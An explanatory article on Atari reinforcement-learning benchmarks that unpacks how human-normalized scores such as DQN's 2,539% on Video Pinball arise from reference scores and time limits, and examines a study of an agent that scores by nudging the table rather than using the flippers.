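# Atari scores far above human level: what the gaps on Video Pinball, Yars' Revenge and other games show about learned skill

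## How an Atari score becomes a percentage of human performance

Games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, have become a standard test for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Researchers let a program practise a game for days or weeks of game time, average the points it then scores, and compare the result with a person's score. They usually give the comparison as a percentage, where 100% is the score of a professional games tester. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) presented the best-known of these programs, the deep Q-network, or DQN. DQN's percentages over 49 games range from 0% on Montezuma's Revenge to 2,539% on Video Pinball.

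DQN's score of 2,539% on Video Pinball depends in large part on things that have little to do with pinball: the software that runs the game, the rules of the test, and a human reference based on less than four hours of play per game. The percentage therefore may not mean that DQN plays some twenty-five times better than a professional.

### The Arcade Learning Environment

The software is the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) offered as a common testbed for agents. An agent here is a program that chooses joystick actions and learns from the points it receives. The ALE is built on Stella, an open-source program that imitates the Atari console on a modern computer. Stella produces 60 screens per second of game time, each 160 pixels wide and 210 high. The agent can respond with any of 18 actions, which are the nine joystick positions with or without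 the button pressed.

The ALE also tracks the game's score, and the agent's reward is typically the change in score from one frame to the next. An action that brings points earns a positive reward, and one that brings none earns zero, regardless of how good or bad the move looks to a human observer. The agent gets no manual or explanation of what the shapes on the screen are.

Commercial games are attractive as tests because their designers had no stake in any particular learning method. The drawback is that they wrote the scoring rules to entertain people. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) warn in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that score "is not necessarily an indicator of AI progress", because in some games an agent can collect small rewards in a loop and ignore what a human player would see as the point of the game. They still use score as their measure, as nearly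 everyone does.

### What DQN learns from

DQN is a neural network that takes in the last four screens as grey images of 84 by 84 pixels. For each available action, it estimates the points still to come if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as it can afterwards. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate. At the start the estimates are arbitrary, and the agent presses buttons at random. For each action taken, the training procedure moves the old estimate slightly towards the sum of the reward that followed and the network's own estimate for the next screen. Over many repetitions, a point scored raises the estimates for the screens that led up to it. To keep learning stable, the procedure trains on random samples from a large store of past experience and takes its target values from an older copy of the network that it refreshes only occasionally. Mnih and his co-workers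 trained a new network for each game but used the same design and settings throughout.

Researchers judge DQN by its game score but train it on clipped rewards, in which every gain counts as +1 and every loss as −1, whatever its size. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) introduced reward clipping in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the forerunner of the 2015 paper, because scores differ so much in scale between games that one learning rate would not otherwise suit them all. They also noted the drawback that the agent cannot tell a large reward from a small one, so a target worth 10 points counts the same as one worth 1,000.

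DQN also discounts future rewards, multiplying a reward's value by 0.99 for each decision before it arrives. The agent makes fifteen decisions per second, so a point ten seconds away counts for about 22% of a point now. The test adds up the game's own points without clipping or discounting, and the raw score is the average of these totals. In effect, DQN learns to score often and soon, and its raw score is high to the extent that this also yields many points in the game.

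### How a test game starts and stops

Some Atari games can go on forever. In Tennis, for example, an agent can prolong the game indefinitely by not serving. Bellemare and colleagues therefore capped every game at five minutes, or 18,000 frames. The 2015 test of DQN used the same limit. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) follows the DQN test in most respects but lets the trained agent play for up to 30 minutes, or 108,000 frames.

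The ALE was originally deterministic, so the same button presses from the same opening screen always gave the same game. An agent could in principle memorize one good sequence and replay it without looking at the screen. For this reason, the DQN test began each game with a random number of "no-ops" (actions that do nothing), up to 30, before the agent took over. It also replaced the agent's choice with a random action 5% of the time.

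For a harder test, Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, started the agent from 100 positions per game taken from a professional's play and counted only the points it scored from there. These "human starts" had a 30-minute limit that included the time the professional had already played. On Space Invaders, DQN reached 121% of the human reference with no-op starts and 99% with human starts. DQN's raw score fell from 1,975.5 to 1,449.7, but the human and random reference scores also changed, so the lower percentage reflects all three changes.

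Both methods alter only the opening position, and everything after it stays deterministic. Machado and colleagues instead proposed sticky actions, which give the emulator a 25% chance at every frame of repeating the previous action and ignoring the new one. They tested whether this exposes memorization with the Brute, a program that records the action sequences it has tried and follows the best one. In the deterministic ALE, the Brute averaged 1,432 points on Space Invaders, more than twice DQN's score in the same experiment. With sticky actions it fell to 148, the same as random button-pressing. DQN's score went from 673 to 687, and its scores on the other four games also changed little, which suggests that it was not relying on a memorized sequence, at least in these five games.

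DQN's score of 673 on Space Invaders is about a third of the 1,975.5 it scored in 2015. Both scores are correct, but they come from different training and testing procedures. To get the 673, Machado's team trained DQN for 50 million frames and averaged its scores over the last 100 games, while it was still learning. The 2015 score came from roughly four times as much training, followed by a separate test of the best network found during training.

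### The tester's conditions and the agent's

Mnih and colleagues compared the agents with a professional games tester. The tester used the same emulator as the agents and could not pause, save or reload. The tester also played without sound because the agents had none.

| | Tester | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation for each game | about 2 hours of practice | about 38 days of game time |
| Input | emulator picture at 60 frames per second, no sound | last four processed frames in grey, no sound |
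| Test games averaged | around 20 | 30 |
| Time limit per test game | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |

The test itself is fairly even-handed, but DQN gets 38 days of play to prepare, some 450 times the person's two hours. The DQN paper puts the training at 50 million frames, which would be under ten days. The 38 days fits *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, in which van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) followed the same setup and counted 50 million decisions of four frames each, or 200 million frames. A person, however, already knows what a ladder or a missile is, while DQN has to learn this from the pixels. Bellemare and colleagues had already raised this difficulty with human references, and had also noted that people often play without trying to maximize their score.

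A score of 100% matches one professional tester who had practiced that game for about two hours and played for at most five minutes at a time. The setup was not meant to establish how well a human can play, so the tester's score should not be mistaken for a world record. It is hard to say how much practice would make the comparison fair.

### The formula and a worked case

Points on different games are not comparable. A raw score of 30 is a respectable result in Breakout and next to nothing in Space Invaders. So the 2015 paper measures each agent on a scale with two fixed points. Zero is the random score, the average raw score of an agent that presses buttons at random, and 100 is the tester score, the average raw score of the professional. The result is the human-normalized score:

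human-normalized score = 100 × (agent − random) / (tester − random)

For Space Invaders, van Hasselt and colleagues reprint raw scores of 148.0 for random play, 1,652.3 for the tester and 1,975.5 for DQN in their appendix. DQN gained 1,827.5 points over random play, and the tester gained 1,504.3. Dividing DQN's gain by the tester's and multiplying by 100 gives 121.49%.

DQN scored 323 points more than the tester, or about a fifth more. The percentage is close to that ratio because the tester scored far above the random score of 148, so subtracting 148 from both scores makes little difference. This makes Space Invaders a useful comparison for games with stranger percentages. The 2015 paper sets the threshold for "human-level" at 75%, so an agent can count as human-level while scoring clearly less than the tester. DQN reached that threshold on 29 of the 49 games.

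*Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, a later paper, uses a variant of the formula that divides by the absolute difference between the human and random scores. This changes the result only in games where random play outscores the human.

### What moves the percentage besides play

Three things other than the quality of play can change the result: the random score, the tester score and the length of play.

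The human tester's score has the plainest effect on the percentage, and published references for the same game differ. In their 2013 paper, Mnih and colleagues gave the human score on Space Invaders as 3,690, a median after about two hours of play. With that figure and the 2013 random score of 179, DQN's 1,975.5 points come out at 51% rather than 121%. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017) uses a Space Invaders reference of 1,668.7, practically unchanged from 2015, but its Beam Rider reference is 16,926.5, where the 2015 paper had 5,774.7. With the newer reference, DQN's 2015 result on Beam Rider drops from 120% to 39%. The Assault reference fell from 1,496.4 to 742.0, which would raise DQN's result there from 246% to 604%. Longer games might explain the higher reference on Beam Rider, but they can hardly explain the lower one on Assault.

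The choice of random score usually has little effect on the percentage. On Space Invaders, using a random score of 179 instead of 148, with the same 2015 tester score, changes DQN's result by less than half a percentage point. Mnih and colleagues had their random agent choose an action ten times per second, about as fast as a person can press the fire button. When they tried sixty times per second, DQN's percentage changed by more than 5% in only six games.

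The random score strongly affects the percentage when the human score is close to it. The original ALE paper provides an example, because its human scores came from a beginner who had never played an Atari 2600 game. Bellemare and colleagues said they did not mean these scores as accurate benchmarks. On Seaquest the beginner averaged 156 points, while the professional of 2015 averaged 20,181.8. DQN scored 5,286, which is 26% of the professional's level on the normalized scale. With the beginner as the reference, DQN's score would be 5,956% using the 2015 random score of 68.4, and 10,788% using the ALE paper's random score of 108. The two random scores differ by about 40 points in a game where the professional averages over 20,000, yet that difference nearly doubles the percentage.

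The time limit affects scores in any game that a good player can keep going. With a five-minute limit, the human reference scores are 309.6 on the racing game Enduro and 20,181.8 on Seaquest. With human starts and a 30-minute limit, Nair and colleagues list 740.2 and 40,425.8. On Space Invaders, the reference is slightly lower with the longer limit, at 1,464.9 compared with 1,652.3. The starting positions changed along with the limit, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of time, but one would expect this pattern if the shorter limit cut off some games while others ended before reaching it.

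An agent that almost never loses a life and scores at a steady rate collects six times as many points in 30 minutes as in five, without playing any better. If the human tester's score still comes from five-minute games, the agent's percentage grows by roughly the same factor.

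## Video Pinball: how 2.5 times the tester's score became 2,539%

Video Pinball simulates a pinball table. The player launches a ball, which scores points when it hits bumpers and targets, and uses flippers to keep it from rolling out at the bottom. Across the 49 games in the 2015 test, DQN got its highest percentage on Video Pinball, well above its second highest, about 1,700% on Boxing.

DQN averaged 42,684.1 points over its 30 test games, and the tester averaged 17,297.6 over around 20. DQN's average was therefore just under 2.5 times the tester's. The random score accounts for the difference between that ratio and 2,539%.

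### The calculation

An agent that pressed buttons at random averaged 16,256.9 points on Video Pinball, which is 94% of what the professional managed. The formula subtracts this random score from both of the others:

tester's gain over random play = 17,297.6 − 16,256.9 = 1,040.7

DQN's gain over random play = 42,684.1 − 16,256.9 = 26,427.2

human-normalized score = 100 × 26,427.2 / 1,040.7 = 2,539%

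So DQN's margin over random play was about 25 times the tester's. That ratio is correct, but the tester beat random play by only 1,041 points in a game where random play scores more than 16,000.

Dividing every term by the tester's score makes the effect easier to see:

human-normalized score = 100 × (agent/tester − random/tester) / (1 − random/tester)

On Video Pinball, the agent scored 2.468 times as much as the tester, and random play scored 0.940 times as much. Subtracting the random score leaves 1.528 on the top of the fraction and 0.0602 on the bottom. Dividing by 0.0602 multiplies the top by 16.6. On Space Invaders, where random play earns only 9% of the tester's score, the division multiplies the top by just 1.1.

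When the games are ranked by the plain ratio of DQN's score to the tester's, Boxing comes first at 16.7 and Breakout second at 12.6. Video Pinball drops to ninth, behind Atlantis and Demon Attack. The plain ratio has faults too. Boxing scores, for example, can fall below zero, which makes a ratio meaningless. But the ranking does show that the high percentages on Boxing and Breakout come mostly from the points the agent scored, while the "2,539%" on Video Pinball comes mostly from subtracting the random-play score.

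### Why pressing buttons at random earns so much

The likely reason is that most points come from the ball bouncing around, with little help from the player. In Space Invaders, a player has to hit something to score, and random shots mostly miss. In pinball, the ball keeps moving once it is in play, and the player gets points when it hits a bumper, whether or not they aimed for it. A good player can keep the ball in play for longer and perhaps steer it towards better targets, but a player with no control still collects points for as long as the ball stays up.

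The scores fit this explanation. Among the 49 games, excluding those with negative scores, Video Pinball has the random score closest to the tester's. Krull is next, with random play earning 67% of the tester's score, followed by Time Pilot at 60%.

The faster random agent that Mnih and colleagues tried supports the same conclusion. It chose an action sixty times per second instead of ten, which changed DQN's result by more than 5% in only six games. Video Pinball was not one of them, even though its percentage is extremely sensitive to the random score. For the change to stay within 5%, the random average of 16,257 must have shifted by fewer than 60 points. Pressing the buttons six times as often apparently made almost no difference to the score.

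### A thousand points either way

The tester's gain over random play is so small that modest changes in the tester's play would have produced a very different percentage. The following table varies the tester's average while keeping DQN's score and the random score fixed.

| Tester's average | Tester's gain over random play | DQN's percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 18,297.6 (1,000 more) | 2,040.7 | 1,295% |
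| 17,797.6 (500 more) | 1,540.7 | 1,715% |
| 17,297.6 (as published) | 1,040.7 | 2,539% |
| 16,797.6 (500 fewer) | 540.7 | 4,888% |
| 16,297.6 (1,000 fewer) | 40.7 | 64,932% |

A thousand points is about 6% of the tester's score. If the tester had scored that much higher, DQN's percentage would have roughly halved; a score that much lower would have multiplied it by more than 25. If the tester had scored another 41 points lower, the formula would have divided by approximately zero. On Space Invaders, changing the tester's score by 6% in either direction leaves DQN's result between 114% and 130%.

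DQN's own score affects the percentage far less. If DQN had scored a thousand points more or fewer, the figure would have been 2,635% or 2,443%, a change of a few percent. The same change in the tester's average can shift the figure by a factor of two or twenty-five.

The error bars in the 2015 paper's chart show the standard deviation of DQN's scores over its 30 test games. They do not show how far the tester's average could have been off by chance, which is the uncertainty that matters on Video Pinball.

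The standard error of an average (the amount by which it typically misses the true value) is the standard deviation of the individual games divided by the square root of the number of games. With 20 games, the divisor is about 4.5. Measuring the tester's gain of 1,041 points to within 10% would require a standard error of about 104 points, so the tester's scores could typically vary by only about 465 points around their average of 17,298. That would be remarkably consistent for pinball, where one unlucky bounce can lose the player a ball.

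If the games instead varied by 4,650 points, or 27% of the average, the standard error would be as large as the whole gain. A second set of 20 games by the same person would then put the tester below random play about one time in six. These spreads are hypothetical, but 27% does not seem too high for this game. Twenty games may well have been too few to establish how far ahead of random play the tester was.

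### Conflicting reference scores

Later papers use different reference scores for Video Pinball, so the changes described above are not only hypothetical. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) lists a random score of 15,720.98 and a tester score of 17,667.9. It credits its human scores to the 2015 paper, although that paper gives 17,297.6. *Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022), which is about predicting an agent's median result over 57 games from a handful of games, also lists a tester score of 17,667.9 but uses a random score of 0.0.

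The percentages below come from applying each pair of reference scores to the same three raw scores, all from the five-minute test with no-op starts. Double DQN is a version of DQN that is less prone to overestimating future points, and Gorila is a version that trains on many machines in parallel.

| References | Random score | Tester score | DQN (42,684) | Double DQN (70,009) | Gorila (157,550) |
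|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mnih and colleagues | 16,256.9 | 17,297.6 | 2,539% | 5,165% | 13,577% |
| Toromanoff and colleagues | 15,721.0 | 17,667.9 | 1,385% | 2,788% | 7,285% |
| Aitchison and colleagues | 0.0 | 17,667.9 | 242% | 396% | 892% |

In the first two pairs of references, the random scores differ by 3% and the tester scores by 2%, as one would expect from two measurements of a noisy game. But together these small differences nearly double the tester's gain, from 1,041 points to 1,947, which nearly halves every percentage. The higher tester score alone would lower DQN's score from 2,539% to 1,873%.

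The random score of 0.0 is probably a mistake. An average of zero would mean that the random agent never scored a point. For the other 48 games in the 2015 test, Aitchison and colleagues list random scores within half a point of the 2015 ones, but their Video Pinball score differs by more than 16,000 points. They took their human reference scores from the paper on Agent57, a later Atari agent, so the zero may have come from there too. It could be a missing value that someone filled in as 0.

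With a random score of zero, the percentage is simply the agent's score divided by the tester's. The resulting 242% for DQN gives a fairer impression of the two scores than 2,539% does, but only by accident, and using zero distorts the low end of the scale. An agent that pressed buttons at random and scored the usual 16,257 points would be rated at 92% of human performance, well above the 75% that Mnih's team counted as human-level.

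The choice between these references also affects the percentage reported for any later agent, and the difference in percentage points grows as scores rise. An agent that averaged a million points would score 50,556% with the references of Toromanoff and colleagues and 5,660% with those of Aitchison's team. Percentages on this game can be compared across papers only if the papers used the same two reference scores, since the references alone can produce a ninefold difference.

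### When the human scores below random play

In the human-starts test, play begins from positions in a professional's games and can last up to 30 minutes. In this test, random play on Video Pinball scores above the human reference instead of below it, averaging 20,452.0 points against 15,641.1. The human "gain" over random play is therefore −4,810.9.

The longer limit may explain why the random score is higher than in the five-minute test, but it cannot explain why the human score is lower. That could be due to the starting positions, the exclusion of points the person scored before reaching them, or chance. The tester's lead of 1,041 points over random play in one test became a deficit of 4,811 in another, so the lead was probably not a solid measure of human skill at this game.

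A negative gain reverses the scale. The formula still puts random play at 0% and the human at 100%, but the human now has fewer points than the random agent, so lower scores get higher percentages. One fix is to divide by the absolute difference between the references, as Toromanoff's team does for its comparison with world records. The table shows both versions.

| Player | Points with human starts | Formula as written | With the absolute difference |
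|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 15,641.1 | 100% | −100% |
| DQN | 20,228.1 | 4.65% | −4.65% |
| Random play | 20,452.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Gorila | 112,093.4 | −1,905% | 1,905% |
| Double DQN | 148,883.6 | −2,670% | 2,670% |

As written, the formula gives the best player the worst result. Double DQN scored more than nine times as many points as the human reference but would receive −2,670%. Using the absolute difference restores the right order, and the published percentages for these three agents all have the signs it produces. But 100% no longer means human performance. The human reference gets −100%, and an agent would need 25,262.9 points to reach 100%, which is not the score of any player. An agent with 25,000 points would beat the human score by 60% and still fall short of "human performance" on this scale. The Gorila paper omits Video Pinball from its chart of human-starts results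 because the human score was below the random one, but still gives a percentage for it in a table.

This test also affects how to read the 2,539%, because it shows that even DQN's advantage over random play depended on where the game began. DQN scored 26,427 points more than random play with no-op starts, but 224 fewer with human starts. Its average fell by more than half even though the time limit was longer, so whatever earned it the extra points near the opening of a game did not carry over to positions from someone else's game. Gorila and Double DQN showed that high scores were possible from those positions.

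### What the percentage supports

As long as the tester outscores random play by any margin, a human-normalized score is above 100% exactly when the agent outscores the tester. DQN is above 100% on Video Pinball with all three pairs of references for no-op starts, at 242%, 1,385% and 2,539%. The percentage cannot be used this way with human starts, but DQN's raw score was still higher than the human reference, by 4,587 points or 29%.

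So there is good evidence that DQN scored more points than the professional under the conditions of these tests, but the percentage doesn't reliably show how many times better it played. Reading 2,539% as "25 times better" treats the tester's 1,041 points over random play as one unit of pinball skill. That unit nearly doubles with a slightly different pair of reference scores, and it turns negative with another starting procedure. It also doesn't show how well people can play the game, since Toromanoff's team lists a human record of more than 89 million points. Nothing in DQN's score of 42,684 shows whether it earned those points by good flipper play or in some other way.

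## Video Pinball: how the agent scores without the flippers

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) trained an agent on Video Pinball and found that it scored without using the flippers, though a high score at pinball would normally suggest good flipper play. The agent kept the ball in play by nudging, a control that shakes the simulated table the way players bump a real one.

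The team trained a new network, separate from the one that scored 2,539% in 2015, using a public reimplementation of DQN with the same network design. They replaced 10% of the trained agent's actions with random ones, compared with 5% in the 2015 test. They cite the 2015 results for the claim that the agent outplays people. Their study therefore shows one way a DQN can learn to play this game, which the 2015 network may or may not have learned too.

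### From a decision back to the screen

DQN's estimates of future points give no hint of which parts of the screen they depend on. To find out, the team used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards through the network:

1. Show the network a screen and take its highest estimate, the one that decides the action. This number is the "relevance" that the method shares out.
2. Divide it among the neurons in the layer below, in proportion to how much each one pushed the estimate up.
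3. Divide each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, by the same rule. A neuron that feeds several others adds up what it receives from all of them.
4. Continue down to the pixels.

As a formula, the relevance of neuron *i* is

R_i = Σ_j (q_ij / Σ_k q_kj) × R_j

where R_j is the relevance of a neuron *j* in the layer above, q_ij is the contribution of neuron *i* to neuron *j*, and the sum over *k* covers all the neurons that feed *j*. For the Atari agents, the contribution is the neuron's output times the weight of the connection, with negative values set to zero. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 6 and three inputs that contribute 4, 2 and −3. The first two inputs receive 4 and 2, and the third receives nothing. The total stays at 6 from layer to layer, so the shares of all the pixels add up to the original estimate.

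The lowest layer needs a different rule because the black background has a pixel value of zero and would otherwise never receive any relevance. In this layer, the method divides the relevance according to the squared weights. To make a heatmap, the team then added up the results for the four screens, scaled them so that the largest value was 1, and stretched them to the size of the game picture. If the area around the ball is bright, much of the estimate came through the pixels there.

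### Two channels at the top of the table

The table has a narrow channel in each of its upper corners, and the ball scores when it passes through either one. At first the heatmaps are brightest around the ball and the right-hand channel. The agent nudges the ball towards that channel and lets it rebound through exactly four times. Each pass also changes the icons at the bottom of the screen, which light up in the heatmaps too. After the fourth pass the middle icon turns into an X and the agent gets an extra ball.

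According to the paper's main text, the four passes activate a multiplier, but according to its appendix, they earn an extra ball. The appendix appears to be right. Atari's page for the game also lists an extra ball as the reward for four hits on the "ATARI rollover", with a large X to indicate it.

The game gives no further extra balls until the player loses one. At this point the bright area of the heatmap moves from the icons to the left-hand channel. The agent nudges the ball across the table and bounces it through that channel repeatedly, using the wall and a block below to send it back. Each pass scores as much as one on the right and also raises a counter that sets the bonus the player gets when the ball is lost. According to Lapuschkin and colleagues, the agent can continue this indefinitely.

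If an agent can do this, its game has no natural end, so its score depends heavily on the time limit. The agent would miss the bonus for any ball still in play when time ran out.

### Nudging among human players

Nudging is an intended control. Atari says the game requires skillful use of the flippers, but on its page it also tells players to nudge the ball with the joystick and warns them not to overdo it. Too much nudging causes a "tilt", after which the ball scores no more points and the player loses any extra balls earned. The agent nudges constantly, but not enough to trigger a tilt.

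Human players have worked out much the same method. Justin (2021) ran a two-week Video Pinball contest on an Atari forum, using a setting with two extra holes for the ball to fall through. Two entrants first scored 10,932 and 14,029, and one of them compared the game to watching a pachinko machine, in which the ball mostly bounces around on its own. A player called RickR scored 360,061. When Justin asked for tips, RickR answered "It's all about the nudge" and recommended concentrating on the two channels at the top. Another forum member said mastering the nudge was the key to extra balls and multipliers.

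None of these scores came from a five-minute test, so they are not directly comparable with DQN's 42,684 or the professional tester's 17,298. They do show how much more players score when they can nudge well. The tester's narrow lead over random play would fit someone who had not yet learned to use the channels.

Indie Gamer Chick's *Video Pinball, Bumper Bash, and Midnight Magic (Atari 2600) Reviews* is much harsher about the game but takes a similar view of the controls. The reviewer calls it "a slightly interactive screensaver" and finds that players cannot reasonably aim with the flippers, so nudging is the only real way to play. By nudging, the reviewer once raised one channel's counter from 3 to 9 in a single streak, but needed several games to get the ball into position.

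It is harder to establish whether record holders rely on nudging. Atari Compendium's *ATARI VCS/2600 Scoreboard* lists a best score of 91,862,206, which Steven Germershausen set in about 12 hours, but includes no description of how he played. He averaged nearly 128,000 points a minute. If the flippers are as imprecise as the reviewer found them, it is hard to see how anyone could sustain that rate without nudging, but this is an inference from the score.

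### Loophole or fair play

The "Clever Hans" of the paper's title was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions. Lapuschkin's team use the name for programs that get the right answer for the wrong reason. Their main example is an image classifier that recognized horses by a source tag in the corner of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had this tag. When the researchers pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

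Lapuschkin and colleagues discuss the pinball agent alongside this classifier. In the main text, they call nudging a "loophole" and write that the agent learned to "abuse" the tilt threshold. This concerns them because a real pinball machine would tilt after a few strong movements, and because the agent might fail if someone updated the game to prevent excessive nudging. They are milder in the appendix, where they describe the agent as playing by the rules while exploiting a weak point. They consider this "certainly fine" in an Atari game, though people might not accept it in real life.

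The comparison with the horse classifier seems too harsh. A tag in the corner has nothing to do with whether a photograph shows a horse, and the classifier gives wrong answers when the tag is missing or misplaced. But a nudge actually moves the ball, and the ball scores points. The agent scores for the wrong reason only if the score was supposed to measure something else, such as flipper play. That is a fair complaint about how people interpret the score, but a weaker objection to the agent, which was never rewarded for using the flippers.

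The concern about an update is more about how well the skill carries over than about fairness. RickR's method would also stop working if the game tilted after two nudges. A person would presumably notice and go back to the flippers, but a trained agent that no longer learns could not make that change. The worry is reasonable, but it applies to almost any specialized way of playing, including ones that nobody would call a trick.

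High-score sites disagree on similar questions. Atari Compendium bans glitches and scoring anomalies but allows "point-pressing", in which a player keeps collecting easy points in one place. It sometimes notes the practice beside a score. In Infiltrate, one player scored 2,043,600 by sitting in a corner and firing, and the site lists a separate best of 100,250 without that method. Its Video Pinball record has no such note. LvlUpScore (2023), another high-score site, discourages excessive point farming in its general rules, and its voters may reject a score because of it. Those rules appear on an entry for Breakout, but the site might well object to a pinball that spends hours in one channel too.

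The agent's play is fairly clearly allowed. It uses a documented control, avoids the documented penalty and doesn't depend on a programming error, though some players might still consider it unsporting.

### Whether it takes skill

The play also seems to require skillful control. The agent has to bring a fast ball to a narrow opening, send it back through several times, and limit its nudges to avoid a tilt. It makes 15 decisions a second, and random actions replace 10% of them, or one or two every second, so a memorized sequence of nudges would soon go wrong. To keep the ball in the channel, the agent must be responding to where the ball is.

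Lapuschkin and colleagues also see "highly strategic behavior" in the order of play. They say the agent secures an extra ball to prolong the game, then switches sides to build up a bonus in case it loses the current ball. This explanation fits poorly with how DQN learns, although a thoughtful human would explain the same moves this way.

With the 2015 settings, DQN values a point one minute away at about 0.01% of a point now. If the agent can keep the ball up for minutes, an extra ball or a bonus that arrives only after it loses that ball should have almost no influence on what it does. Reward clipping reduces the influence of a bonus further, because the size of a bonus awarded all at once then makes no difference. The extra ball could have mattered earlier in training, when the agent still lost the ball quickly. A reward 20 seconds away keeps only about 5% of its value, but that is perhaps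 enough to learn from.

A simpler possible explanation for the switch is that the ball is easier to keep bouncing in the left-hand channel and points come sooner there. The bonus would then be a side effect of the agent seeking immediate reward. The study does not separate these explanations. It provides good evidence that the agent controls the ball skillfully, but much weaker evidence that it is following a plan.

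### Whether it is pinball skill

People who play physical pinball regard nudging as part of the game. A contestant on Justin's forum describes how to bump a machine as the ball touches a post, and how to "work the top lanes" so that the ball drops into the desired one. Matthews, who started playing in the early 1970s, gives nudging its own section in a guide to older electromechanical machines. So the agent has learned a technique that pinball players use, and it applies it in roughly the same place an experienced player would.

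The tilt mechanism on a real pinball table limits players to occasional nudges, so they rely mainly on the flippers. Video Pinball is lenient enough for nudging to replace the flippers entirely. Nudging seems to be similarly effective in other simulations. TASVideos, a site for game runs that people assemble frame by frame with software tools, lists bumping the table as the big advantage to exploit in the Nintendo game Pin\*Bot.

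The agent learned a real skill that makes it strong at Video Pinball, but calling it "pinball skill" is misleading because it is very limited. The same method would be useless in Bumper Bash, another pinball game for the same console, because that game has flippers but no nudge.

### What the heatmaps can establish

The claim that the agent ignores the flippers is based partly on watching it play and partly on heatmaps, which stay dark around the flippers. Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that the heatmaps from a single game are enough to show this, while someone who only watched the agent play would need to see many more games. But ignoring the flippers is only one of several possible causes of a dark area.

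The flippers are always in the same place, so an agent could use them well while looking only at the ball, as a human player does. A heatmap shows which pixels an estimate depends on, but not which buttons the agent presses. A count of the agent's actions, which the software could easily record, would be better evidence of whether it uses the flippers.

The chosen form of LRP also sets negative contributions to zero, so if a ball near the flippers lowers the agent's estimate, the heatmap does not show that influence. Scaling every heatmap by its brightest point can make small but real contributions elsewhere in the image hard to see.

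A heatmap also explains the size of a single estimate, while the agent's decision depends on how the estimates for different actions compare. The team note that a trained network's estimates usually differ only slightly between actions. Suppose the agent expects 10.0 points from a nudge and 9.9 from a flipper. LRP divides the whole 10.0, nearly all of which the two actions share. The bright area around the channel may therefore show why the agent rates its situation highly, but little about why it chose to nudge.

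Other methods can explain the same network differently. The team compared LRP with sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the network's estimate would change if a pixel changed slightly. In Breakout, LRP highlighted a gap that the agent had opened in the wall of bricks, and sensitivity analysis did not. The team counts this in LRP's favor because the agent was visibly using the gap. That is reasonable, but it uses the observed behavior to validate the heatmap, so the heatmap cannot also be independent proof of the behavior.

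When the team cut the tag out of horse pictures, the horse classifier's response weakened considerably, which showed that the tag mattered. Their evidence about the pinball agent is weaker because it consists of heatmaps and observed games. It also comes from one trained agent, whereas they repeated their Breakout measurements over six training runs. The visible play makes it very likely that this agent scored by nudging. It is much less certain how often a DQN learns to play this way, or what share of the 2015 score came from nudging. The study also doesn't show how the later agents that neared a million points on this game were playing.

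The nudging method might also help explain why the 2015 DQN lost its lead over random play with human starts. An agent with one well-practiced routine could struggle if it took over with the ball somewhere unfamiliar. But after losing that ball, it would get a fresh launch and could try the routine again, so this can be at most part of the explanation.

### Taking the nudge away

The direct test is to disable nudging and measure the score again. A small program between the agent and the emulator could do this without changing the game, by replacing every nudge with an action that does nothing. If the trained agent depends on nudging, its score should fall to near that of random play. Disabling only the flippers should make almost no difference. This second result would be especially informative, because it doesn't rely on interpreting a heatmap to test the claim that the agent ignores the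 flippers.

Lowering the tilt threshold would answer the concern about an updated game, though it would probably require changing the game program. Researchers could lower it in steps and measure how quickly the score drops. An agent that uses nearly all the nudges the game permits would start to tilt at the first reduction, while one that nudges sparingly would keep its score through more reductions and might even play well on something closer to a real machine.

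Both tests use an agent that has already been trained. Finding out whether DQN can learn to play with the flippers would require training a new agent with nudging disabled from the start. A low score would not necessarily mean the agent had learned poorly, since the flippers may be too crude for anyone to aim with. For comparison, a person would need to practice and play without nudging. A random agent would also need to play without it, because some of its button presses nudge the table.

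## Atlantis and Asterix: scores set by the clock and the counter

An agent that can keep a pinball in play indefinitely gets a score that depends on when the test stops. Atlantis is a clearer case. The player defends an underwater city by shooting at enemy ships that fly overhead, and the game ends when the ships have destroyed the city. An agent that shoots well enough never reaches that end, and its score is then simply

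score = points per minute × minutes allowed

The agent's play determines the points per minute, but the researchers choose the number of minutes.

### One agent at three time limits

*Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) introduced an agent of the same name that combines six published improvements to DQN. Toromanoff and colleagues later retrained it and recorded its average scores after 5 minutes of play, after 30 minutes, and with practically no time limit. In the table, "endless" means the agent was still gaining points after 100 hours.

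| Game | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | No limit | 30-minute score / 5-minute score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 2,765 | 2,765 | 2,765 | 1.0 |
| Enduro | 370 | 2,333 | 6,044 | 6.3 |
| Video Pinball | 96,345 | 656,572 | 2,197,678 | 6.8 |
| Atlantis | 129,392 | 858,765 | endless | 6.6 |
| Defender | 18,525 | 30,976 | endless | 1.7 |

On Space Invaders, the agent lost all its lives within five minutes, so a longer limit made no difference. On Atlantis, Rainbow scored 6.6 times as many points in 30 minutes as in five. It scored 25,878 points per minute in the first five minutes and 29,175 per minute in the next 25. Because the pace was nearly the same, the extra 729,373 points came almost entirely from the extra time.

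Longer games raise the human-normalized score by a slightly larger factor than the raw score. With the 2015 Atlantis reference scores of 12,850 for random play and 29,028.1 for the human tester, Rainbow gets 720% after five minutes and 5,229% after thirty. The second figure is inflated because the tester's score still comes from five-minute games.

A longer limit can also reveal real differences, as long as the agent still dies sometimes. Toromanoff's team tested a second agent, Rainbow-IQN, at several stages of its training on Atlantis:

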